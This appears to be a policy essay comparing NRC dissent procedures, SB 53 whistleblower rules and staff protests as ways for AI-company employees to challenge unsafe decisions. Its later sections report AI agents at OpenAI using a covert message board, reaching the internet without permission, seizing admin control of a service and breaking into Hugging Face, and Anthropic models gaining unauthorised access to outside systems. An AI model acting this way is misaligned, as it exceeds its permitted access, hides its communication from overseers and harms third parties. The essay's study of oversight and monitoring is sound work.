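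The employee normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she fills in a form stating which position she disputes, what she thinks will happen if the agency keeps that position, and what the agency could do instead. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and can suggest colleagues for the review panel. She can do all of this during working hours.

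A programme manager has 10 business days to screen the employee's form and another 10 to look for an informal settlement. If there is none, the agency has 10 days to appoint a panel, normally of three people, including someone from her list of nominees if she supplied one. The chair is usually from another office and can't be her boss or her boss's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, which makes it harder for the members to answer an easier question than the one she asked. They then have 75 business days to report, and should ignore her qualifications and possible motives.

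The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and has 30 business days to issue it with reasons. The director may reject the panel's recommendations. The procedure's main weakness is that the director may have approved the position the employee disputes. The employee can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. The target for an appeal is 77 business days, and the result is final. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal.

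Once the case is closed, the dissenter can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to publish the file, with her name removed if she prefers. Managers decide how much to release. If the NRC seeks public comment on a document that is the subject of a public dissent, the official notice must mention the dissent, so outsiders can read an expert's case against the proposal before they comment.

The NRC does not accept anonymous opinions under this procedure, but a manager can file an opinion for an employee and pass messages back and forth without naming her. Filing does not give her the right to refuse work, and she must carry out tasks that follow from the final decision even if she still thinks it is wrong.

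### How long an answer takes

The stages in the 2023 directive add up to 135 business days, or about six months, and many decisions take effect much sooner. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with only one generator available. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and agency staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. Under the 2023 timetable, staff who filed on the first day of a 62-day extension would get their answer about four months after it ended.

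Managers can act sooner if an opinion seems to involve an immediate danger to the public, but filing one does not automatically suspend anything. A non-concurrence comes earlier, when the decision is easier to change, but it doesn't guarantee a pause either. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) notes that an official with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. The NRC (2020) kept a procedure for early signing when it revised the rules.

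In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for finishing a non-concurrence to 11 to 15 business days, compared with 59 in the past, and its target for a differing professional opinion to 11 to 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that staff used the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Congress had told the agency to spend effort on each dissent in proportion to its importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also argued that differing views should not consume disproportionate resources.

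Part of the saving comes from letting reviewers work on a dissent full time, which is a clear improvement because they no longer have to fit it around their normal jobs. The NRC also ranks each dissent by safety significance when it arrives and gives fewer resources to those it ranks lower. This is riskier, because the employee and her managers often disagree about how much the issue matters for safety. If the person doing the ranking agrees with the managers that the issue is minor, the dissent gets a brief review because of the very judgment the employee is disputing.

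The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in 7.5 business days on average. These early results are encouraging about speed, but two cases are very few, and neither was a differing professional opinion. The results also don't measure the quality of the reviews, since a quick review can still miss an error.

An AI company would need something close to the new timetable. Ines learned about the release three weeks, or 15 business days, before it was due. If she had filed an NRC-style non-concurrence that day, she would have had an answer just in time. Under the old target for differing professional opinions, the answer would have come about 24 weeks after the release.

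The NRC shortened its deadlines while rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order. The changes include 27 sets of new rules, one of which would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that oversee the NRC's budget, asked for every formal dissent that staff had filed about these changes and for management's responses. A dissent that changed nothing inside the agency may therefore still be useful to Congress later, without anyone leaking it. But Murray and Kaptur could ask for these documents only because they knew that the NRC keeps them and what it calls them.

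### Whether dissent changes decisions

Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from interviews, written comments and earlier studies. Employees who had filed dissents mostly worried that the procedures didn't work, while the managers who ruled on those dissents mostly worried about how much time the procedures took. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but contained nothing on the other concerns, which included the quality of reviews and the independence of reviewers.

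Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. They also agreed that the number of dissents is a poor measure of success, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A fall might mean that managers are settling disagreements earlier, or that employees have given up.

They are right about the numbers, but the measure Harrison suggests instead is no better. It would check whether participants followed the NRC's stated values, and a panel can be courteous and still reach the wrong conclusion. Harrison names the two failures that matter: an employee may keep a sound objection to herself, or she may file it and the agency may wrongly reject it. The agency could look for wrongful rejections by having outside experts re-examine a sample of old cases, which would tell it much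 more than another satisfaction survey.

Harrison also compared the NRC with four other organisations. NASA, the US space agency, lets employees dissent anonymously and has an ombudsman to help settle disputes. It also separates authority over a programme from authority over technical questions, so that the person responsible for the schedule need not be the one who settles engineering disputes. Harrison saw no need for the NRC to copy this separation, because one office there runs the dissent procedures and others make the technical decisions. But the office whose position is in dispute still makes the technical decision. NASA's separation would be especially useful in an AI company, where the executive who rules on a safety tester's objection may also have promised the release date.

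At the Food and Drug Administration's drug-evaluation centre, a manager who goes against a recommendation must explain why in a memo. Staff survey results reportedly improved after the centre made differing opinions more visible, though Harrison gives no figures. The Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation accepts formal objections only to management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. Senior NRC managers opposed narrowing their own procedures in this way, preferring to accept any objection related to the agency's mission and spend less time on minor ones.

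### What happened to NRC staff who dissented

Many NRC employees have thought that filing a differing professional opinion would damage their careers. In a 1994 survey, 25% of respondents considered the climate for filing one favourable and 40% did not. Some called filing one "suicidal to your career". These figures come from the agency's own study of reprisals, which it released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

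The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with nearly all of the increase coming by 2009. Confidence in the formal channels was weaker. In 2015, about a third of employees thought that using them would hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know. Roughly 62% said they would be willing to use them, and 15% said they would not be. Of the unwilling employees, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, or about one in eight of all employees.

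The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* claims that only 15% of the workforce would be willing to use the differing professional opinion programme. The advocacy group seems to have mistaken the share who would be unwilling for the share who would be willing.

It is much harder to tell how often dissenters suffered for speaking up. The inspector general found in 2010 that several employees had received lower performance scores immediately after filing a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the cause. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) quotes a report's warning that the mere perception of consequences could stop employees from raising concerns. The agency also surveyed people who had used the channels, and many believed that they had received lower appraisals,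 been reassigned or been excluded from work as a result.

The NRC blacked out the numbers from that survey, saying the groups were so small that the answers might identify people. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published one of the missing pages. The percentages suggest that nine people who had filed differing professional opinions answered in 2013. In 2016, 100% of the respondents said they had suffered a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent. Samples this small can't give a reliable rate of reprisal, which is a problem for any channel that few people use.

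Official complaints don't reliably show how often dissent led to reprisals. The NRC said there may have been five reports of reprisal over three years, but it had no central record and could have counted one complaint several times. It also had no specific policy against reprisals for dissent, and its anti-harassment policy did not apply to them. Congress later required the NRC to report on its response to the study, and by 2023 the agency had a procedure for allegations of retaliation over safety concerns.

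An AI company should expect its employees to be at least as reluctant as civil servants to use formal dissent channels. An at-will employee with unvested shares risks more by annoying her director than most civil servants do.

### Regulating the climate at nuclear plants

The NRC also expects the plants it regulates to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, and it monitors whether they do. It issued a policy on safety culture in 2011, after problems that included many unresolved issues at the Millstone plant in the 1990s and severe corrosion of a reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, discovered in 2002.

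The opposite is a "chilled work environment", in which several people, or a whole group or shift, have come to believe that managers discourage or punish concerns. The environment counts as chilled even if that belief is mistaken. The NRC can step in because workers have become afraid to make reports at all, whereas a whistleblower statute requires somebody to make a protected report, suffer for it and prove the connection.

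Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that the NRC has required remedies at many plants, including some where a smaller share of workers were afraid than at the NRC itself. He thinks the agency meets its own definition of a chilled environment. The NRC's study found only that the evidence did not conclusively establish this. Lochbaum has the better reading of the definition, which doesn't require hundreds of employees to be afraid. But if "multiple individuals" are enough, almost every large organisation would qualify. A regulator of AI companies would need a more precise test, such as a sharp fall in confidence from one year to the next or a team that scores far below similar teams elsewhere.

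This kind of oversight would suit the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. A regulator could ask the remaining safety staff, in confidence, whether they would still raise a serious objection with their managers. If many said no, the regulator could require OpenAI to repair the damage without first deciding whether anyone had leaked secrets.

Surveys also have drawbacks. Employees who hold shares may give reassuring answers to protect the company, and members of a small team may doubt that their answers are confidential. A company could also improve its score by getting rid of its most worried employees. The regulator should therefore also question people who leave. The NRC surveys its own departing staff, and 7% of respondents who left between January 2014 and March 2017 named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision.

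SB 53 prohibits retaliation for disclosures and requires companies to provide a channel for making them, but it does not require anyone to measure whether employees feel free to speak.

### What AI companies have

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The process covers good-faith reports of the same dangers and violations as the law's anti-retaliation rule. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

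The quarterly summary is probably the most useful part. A director who has read that a safety tester warned about biological weapons can't easily claim later that nobody told the board. Managers who know the board will see a report also have a reason to deal with it properly.

The process is too slow for a decision three weeks away. If Ines reports her test results today, her first monthly update could arrive a week after the release, and the directors might not hear about her report until more than two months after the release. SB 53 doesn't require an independent panel, an appeal or a final decision, so the company could meet every deadline without anyone ruling on whether the filters were good enough. Ines's complaint that the company is moving too fast would not qualify, though the NRC would accept an equally broad objection from its own staff if it concerned a settled policy related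 to the agency's mission.

Anonymity also creates practical problems. To send monthly updates to someone it can't identify, a company needs a two-way messaging system. If Ines's team is small, her manager may still guess that she wrote the report. The NRC's use of a go-between carries the same risk, but before passing on the report, the go-between can at least ask her which details would identify her.

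Companies can offer more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic published its own in December 2025. A published policy lets employees and outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did in a particular case. To show how the channel works in practice, a company would also have to publish how many concerns it received, how long each took to answer and how often the answer changed a decision. It could publish these figures without revealing names or technical details, though a company that received only two or three concerns a year might have to combine several years of data.

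Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026 that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. A worried employee might turn to these evaluators because they understand the technical work and don't answer to her manager. But neither SB 53 nor the AWPA lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected warnings, so she would run the risk that Tomek Korbak's dismissal exposed.

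An employee should therefore get written permission before taking a concern to an embedded evaluator, unless the company has already invited all staff to do so. Companies could remove most of the risk by automatically sending the evaluators a copy of every report made through the official process. The employee would report only to the company, but the evaluators would still learn about her concern and could check whether the company's account of the problem matched hers.

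### What fraud cases show about internal reporting

Most employees who eventually go to a regulator seem to try their employer first. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for information about violations of securities law, found that about three-quarters of recipients had first raised their concerns internally. This is good evidence against the fear that rewards for outside reporting make employees bypass their managers.

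The figure is much weaker evidence that internal reporting works. If a company investigates a complaint, corrects its accounts and satisfies the employee, she has little reason to go to the regulator and will probably never receive an award. The award recipients are mostly people whose companies did not fully solve the problem. But the figure doesn't show that internal reporting usually fails either, because it leaves out everyone whose complaint succeeded.

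Fraud cases are also a poor guide to a dispute like Ines's, because her company could confirm every test result and still disagree with her about the release.

### Recording a disagreement and settling it

A channel that only records disagreements needs to get them to the right people. One that settles them also needs someone who must decide, a deadline and a rule about what happens to the work in the meantime. The table compares the three procedures on these points, using the NRC's 2026 targets and, for the other rules, its earlier directives.

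| Channel | Who decides | When | Further review | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | The official approving the document | 11–15 business days | The employee can file a differing professional opinion | Usually, but the official can sign early for a compelling reason |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Normally the director of the office that produced the document | 11–21 business days | Appeal to the executive director or the commissioners | No, unless managers act on an immediate danger |
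| SB 53 anonymous process | Not specified | No deadline for a decision, but monthly updates | None required | No |

Both NRC procedures require someone to answer the employee's argument, which SB 53 does not clearly do. But neither gives the decision to someone independent of the position in dispute or guarantees that the work will wait until the dispute is decided. A company could technically comply with a similar rule by releasing the model on Friday and sending Ines a well-reasoned rejection the following week.

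For a release, the requirement to wait for an answer matters more than the rest of the procedure, because without it managers benefit from each day the answer is late. The delay need not be long: the NRC's two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. If Ines had filed an objection on the day her managers decided to go ahead, she could have had an answer with more than a week to spare.

The choice of reviewer matters nearly as much. A director who has already approved the release would have to admit a mistake to rule for Ines, and might honestly not see one. A qualified reviewer from another part of the company, with no bonus tied to the release, would find it easier to change the decision. If that reviewer still ruled against her, she would have to help with the release under the NRC's rules, whereas under SB 53's process she may have to help before anyone has ruled.

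## Whether internal voice does more than disclosure to reduce AI risk

Even with a good dissent channel, the company can still reject Ines's objection. She can then keep arguing inside the company or take her test results to an outside authority. The law may protect her for making that report, but the report may still prevent very little harm.

Disclosure prevents harm only if somebody notices the danger and reports it, and an authority then believes the report and acts in time. Internal voice works only if somebody notices the danger and speaks up, and the warning reaches and persuades a person who can change the decision. The table gives an illustrative chance of success for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Nobody has measured the real figures.

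| Step | Disclosure | Internal voice |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody notices the danger: 50% | Somebody notices the danger: 50% |
| Speaking | She reports it to an authority: 10% | She tells her managers: 80% |
| Being heard | The authority believes her: 60% | The warning reaches someone who can change the decision: 60% |
| Action | The authority acts in time: 30% | That person changes the decision: 15% |
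| Whole chain | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Voice does better than disclosure here only because of the figures chosen. The example is more useful for showing that legal protection helps most where fear stops people from speaking. If a strong law raised the share of employees who report to an authority from 10% to 30%, disclosure's success rate would triple, from 0.9% to 2.7%. A law that persuaded every employee to tell managers would raise voice's success rate only from 3.6% to 4.5%, because most employees in the example already do so. Voice usually fails later, when a manager hears the warning and goes ahead anyway, and a ban on retaliation doesn't require managers to change their decisions.

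Both routes also depend on somebody noticing the danger. If the chance of that fell from 50% to 5%, both totals would fall by 90%, no matter how good the law or the managers were.

### What insiders can do without an outside authority

A manager who accepts Ines's argument can postpone the release that afternoon. An authority has to find someone who understands the tests, then work out whether it has the power to act. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, attorneys general from 15 states asked the company to preserve evidence, and Alabama's sent it a subpoena in late August, according to WIRED. California sued in November. These steps were fairly quick for litigation, but they all came after the harm.

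Ines's colleagues also need less explanation because they know how the filters work, which earlier warnings were false alarms and what a delay would cost. An official who receives the same results by email knows none of this and could easily overreact or miss their significance. Managers can also act on a lawful risk as readily as on an unlawful one, so if Ines persuades them that the company is moving too fast, it doesn't matter that no statute covers her remark.

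In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) argues that worried employees can do a lot of good even when the leadership mostly ignores them. Shlegeris imagines a rushed company where only ten people take seriously the danger that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions. They can gather concrete evidence of the danger, research ways to make models more trustworthy, and install safety measures. But they have little political capital, so their measures must require few resources and not slow anybody else down. The company must find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially under these constraints, with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power.

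Some replies to the essay are sceptical. One commenter thinks there are "approximately zero useful things" the ten could do without making anyone else's work harder, since even getting information means bothering other teams. The commenter expects the ten to get closer to 0.3% of the computing power but thinks they could do useful work with it, so the disagreement is about how much cooperation they would need. The commenter allows one likely exception, software that checks afterwards what AI systems have been doing inside the company, and this turned out to be important at OpenAI the following year.

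### Why managers may listen and go ahead anyway

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns about how the company monitored its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* story. The warning had reached people with the power to act on it, but the two employees say the company added no security measures.

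After a security breach that OpenAI told its staff about in April 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo saying that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and said that the memo was unrelated.

Commercial pressure makes it costly to delay a new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information* that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs new models to sell, and an executive who postpones one has to explain the delay to investors.

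Companies can also lose the people who might object. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how executives at Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic people to build safeguards, prioritized their work for a while and then gradually cut their funding. A reply to Shlegeris suggests that a company might learn to avoid hiring people who worry about AI because they keep causing problems. Dismissals can also discourage those who remain from objecting. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, told former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns "could be next", according to NPR. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. But if her former colleagues believe her, executives will hear fewer objections and may mistake the silence for agreement.

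Reorganisation can weaken internal voice even if nobody loses their job. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that this puts the analysis next to the engineering, which many security organisations consider an improvement. But a named team used to be responsible for saying that a model had become too dangerous. Now a tester who thinks so may have to tell the manager in charge of that model.

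Leaders who accept an internal warning can still answer that no company can slow down alone, as several did in September 2026. Some legislators largely agree. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe.

This is a good reason for a company not to stop frontier research for a year by itself, but a poor reason to reject most of what a worried employee asks for. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow its own work even though it can't slow anyone else's, and OpenAI did so after the break-in. Better monitoring of a test, or a two-day halt while somebody reads the logs, would set a company back very little in a race that lasts years. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives were asking about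 monitoring, but the executives replied by citing the release schedule.

### Staff protests and open letters

Employees have more influence when many of them speak together and the company fears losing them. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (trying to "change, rather than escape from" a bad situation). Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, uses this distinction to explain why AI workers had been winning disputes with their employers. The workers shared a professional culture, and their skills were so scarce that management had to take seriously that they might leave. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind telling researchers that they had "a lot of power" for this reason.

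The best example of effective internal voice is the protest over Project Maven, Google's drone contract with the Pentagon. In April 2018, a month after the project became public, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. The project was lawful, so reporting it to a regulator would probably have achieved nothing, but staff pressure changed Google's decision within about three months.

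But employees can't object to a project they haven't heard of. Google kept Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, secret until news of it came out in August 2018. Staff then wrote another protest letter. Two employees, writing anonymously, warned that employees organising against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". For both Maven and Dragonfly, staff sent their mass letter only after the project became public, so internal voice depended partly on disclosure. That disclosure was to the public and to colleagues, which whistleblower statutes generally protect less than a report to an authority.

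Google's concession over Maven also didn't last. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were then reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Google later signed its deal letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose".

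The two protests differ in too many ways to show exactly why one worked and the other didn't. The 2026 protest had fewer signatures, spread across two companies. The Pentagon had also just punished Anthropic for refusing, and each company could expect that if it declined the work, the other would accept it. In 2018, Google only had to let one contract expire.

Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2025) attributes the decision to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. He returned after a chaotic week that included a mass revolt by employees. The revolt may be the clearest demonstration of employee power in the industry's history, and it helped to defeat the board, whose job was to restrain the company. Many of those employees may sincerely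 have thought that the board was wrong. But staff who own shares also have a financial interest in the company's growth, so whether giving employees more power makes a company safer depends on what they want.

The most recent large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A copy of the signatory list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries from staff at leading AI companies, 267 of them anonymous. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, even though Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed. Some may have wanted only to avoid publicity.

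The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, and Altman said it had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

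Many of the leaders already agreed with the letter, so it is weak evidence that employees can change their leaders' minds. It was probably most useful for showing each company that people at rival companies had the same fear, which matters if every company is waiting for the others to move. A report to a regulator about one company could not have done that. The letter also shows how narrow a text has to be for more than a thousand people with different views, including executives, to sign it.

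### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The events at OpenAI between May and July 2026 are a hard test for both internal voice and disclosure, because different employees knew about different parts of what happened. OpenAI's technical report dates the first missed chance to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a company software service, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

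A month later, on 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents had used the service so heavily that it failed. Security staff took it offline the next day and found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

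From 27 June, employees had two weeks to prevent the break-in by stopping a test, which no regulator could have done as easily. But they did not see the danger, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that other staff had seen in May. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", according to WIRED. The company has not explained why the staff who knew did not tell him.

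Stronger whistleblower protection would have done little for the team that in May saw software agents leaving notes for one another and using a forbidden connection. Its members would have struggled to describe this as a danger to more than 50 people, as SB 53 requires, and there is no sign that fear kept them quiet. A right to refuse would not have helped much either. If the people who restarted the tests on 7 July knew no more than the leaders did, they had no reason to decline without first hearing what their colleagues had seen.

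The two employees who had emailed the executives could not have predicted this particular break-in, but they had identified the weakness that let it go unnoticed and put it in writing. The claim that there was nothing to disclose is therefore only partly true.

They may even have been able to make a legally protected report. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. An employee who had reasonable cause to believe that those assurances were false and unlawful could have reported them under section 1102.5 without having to predict a catastrophe. But few engineers would think of a monitoring problem as a misleading statement to consumers, and whether a court would do so depends on allegations that OpenAI has yet to answer at trial.

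Even then, the state might not have acted in time. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If investigators struggled to get details after a publicly admitted attack, they would probably have got even less from a company that could still deny that anything had happened.

It is also easy to judge the staff on call too harshly, because a security team sees many alarms and most come to nothing. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If some of those incidents came before July, an agent in the wrong place may have looked like a familiar, minor problem. That would help explain the decision, but it would also be a good reason for a company to set its stopping rules in advance instead of leaving them to whoever is on call.

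OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. WIRED reports that it is building automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and that an employee who can't respond quickly enough is expected to pause the activity. Staff would not have to win an argument before stopping the work. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, since the company made it after learning what to look for. But the tool is close to the one that even the sceptical commenter thought Shlegeris's ten people could build, and it addresses the problem the two employees had raised.

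### How an outside report strengthens an inside argument

According to the employees, the earlier emails had not led to any extra security measures. OpenAI changed course once the danger was visible from outside the company. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion itself, told the police, and announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. When OpenAI's investigators contacted it on 20 July, the stolen credentials they had found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI went public the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

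This suggests that a credible outside report makes internal voice more effective, but internal voice can also work without one. Security staff took the damaged service offline on 5 July without outside pressure, and engineers routinely persuade their managers to fix problems. An outside report matters most when the safer choice would make the company miss a launch date or lose a lot of money.

It also has to be one that the company can't ignore. Independent security researchers told the *Times* that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages and its users' chats, and that the company initially disregarded their reports. They were outsiders with good evidence, but they had approached the company privately, and at first they did no better than the two employees.

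A credible prospect of disclosure can help even if nobody discloses anything. Suppose Ines's director knows that she could lawfully send her results to the Attorney General, and that an investigator might read his reply to her. He then has a new reason to answer carefully. In the table at the start of this section, tripling the share of employees who report to an authority raised disclosure's success by 1.8 percentage points. If a law that tripled reporting also doubled the chance that managers change a dangerous decision, from 15% to 30%, it would add 3.6 points to the success of voice. Most of the benefit of a good disclosure law could therefore come from changing how managers respond to concerns raised internally.

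Companies may also react by telling employees less. An executive who expects a warning to end up with a regulator can restrict who sees test results, or discourage staff from putting concerns in writing. Fewer people would then notice the next danger, which would weaken both internal voice and disclosure. The law can limit this by requiring companies to keep records of warnings and show them to directors, as SB 53 partly does, but it can't easily make managers share information widely.

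Disclosure can warn other companies, which internal voice can't do. After OpenAI described what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An engineer who won every argument inside OpenAI would have made OpenAI safer, but Anthropic would not have known to search its own records.

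Outside investigators in turn need help from insiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days the three spent working at OpenAI's offices to understand the incident. OpenAI had invited them, its staff helped them, and it could redact what they wrote. They state that, apart from exceptions they note, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact for the investigation, lost his job about five weeks after the report came out. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, employees who fear losing their jobs for helping investigators will help less, and the outside reports will get worse.

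For most technical decisions, internal voice probably prevents more harm than disclosure, because it can reach the right person before the decision takes effect and can be used even when no law has been broken. Its record is much worse when caution would mean delaying work or giving up a contract. OpenAI's leaders heard a sound warning about monitoring and kept to the schedule, and Google signed the kind of contract its staff had opposed. In such cases, employees need someone outside the company who can impose consequences on it, or a rule that delays the work.

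### When AI can do the work that staff refuse

Employees have had bargaining power because companies couldn't easily do without them, and this may be changing. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. If a manager can give a refused task to an AI agent, she no longer has to find a willing colleague, and the work can go ahead even if everyone on the team has seen the same alarming evidence and refuses.

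AI weakens a right to refuse more if it replaces employees' work than if it only makes them more productive. Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 equally productive researchers refuse to work on it. If people do all the work, the project loses 10% of its labour. If AI does 80% of the work without needing those researchers, their refusal removes only 2%, and the company may be able to make up even that by running more agents. But if every agent needs a researcher to choose its tasks and check its results, the project still loses 10%.

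Anthropic's figure isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, because writing code is only part of research. An engineer who directs many agents may be harder to replace than one who wrote all her code by hand, at least while companies rely on people to decide what to build and whether it works. Her bargaining power would fall as AI took over those decisions too. "Pacing the Frontier" warns about that later stage, in which AI systems design their successors faster than people can understand them.

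Automation could also reduce the number of people who know what the company is doing. One reply to Shlegeris describes a company inside the company, where a tiny trusted group runs the most advanced project with AI doing nearly all the work. Leaders might arrange this to prevent leaks or, more worryingly, to seize power. Other employees couldn't refuse work they were never asked to do, or report a project they didn't know about. Even a law that protected every whistleblower would be of little use if the only people with anything to report were those the leaders had picked for their loyalty.

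Faster research leaves less time for both internal voice and disclosure. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If building gets faster and checking doesn't, a review that now finishes well before a release may finish after the next model has replaced the one under review.

AI can help people notice problems, since automated monitors can read far more test records than people can. That would strengthen the first step of both chains, but somebody still has to act on what the monitors find. Hanna's company needs her signature before it releases an agent, so she would keep her influence even if AI did everything else in her job, at least until the company dropped that rule. A law could require the company to keep it.
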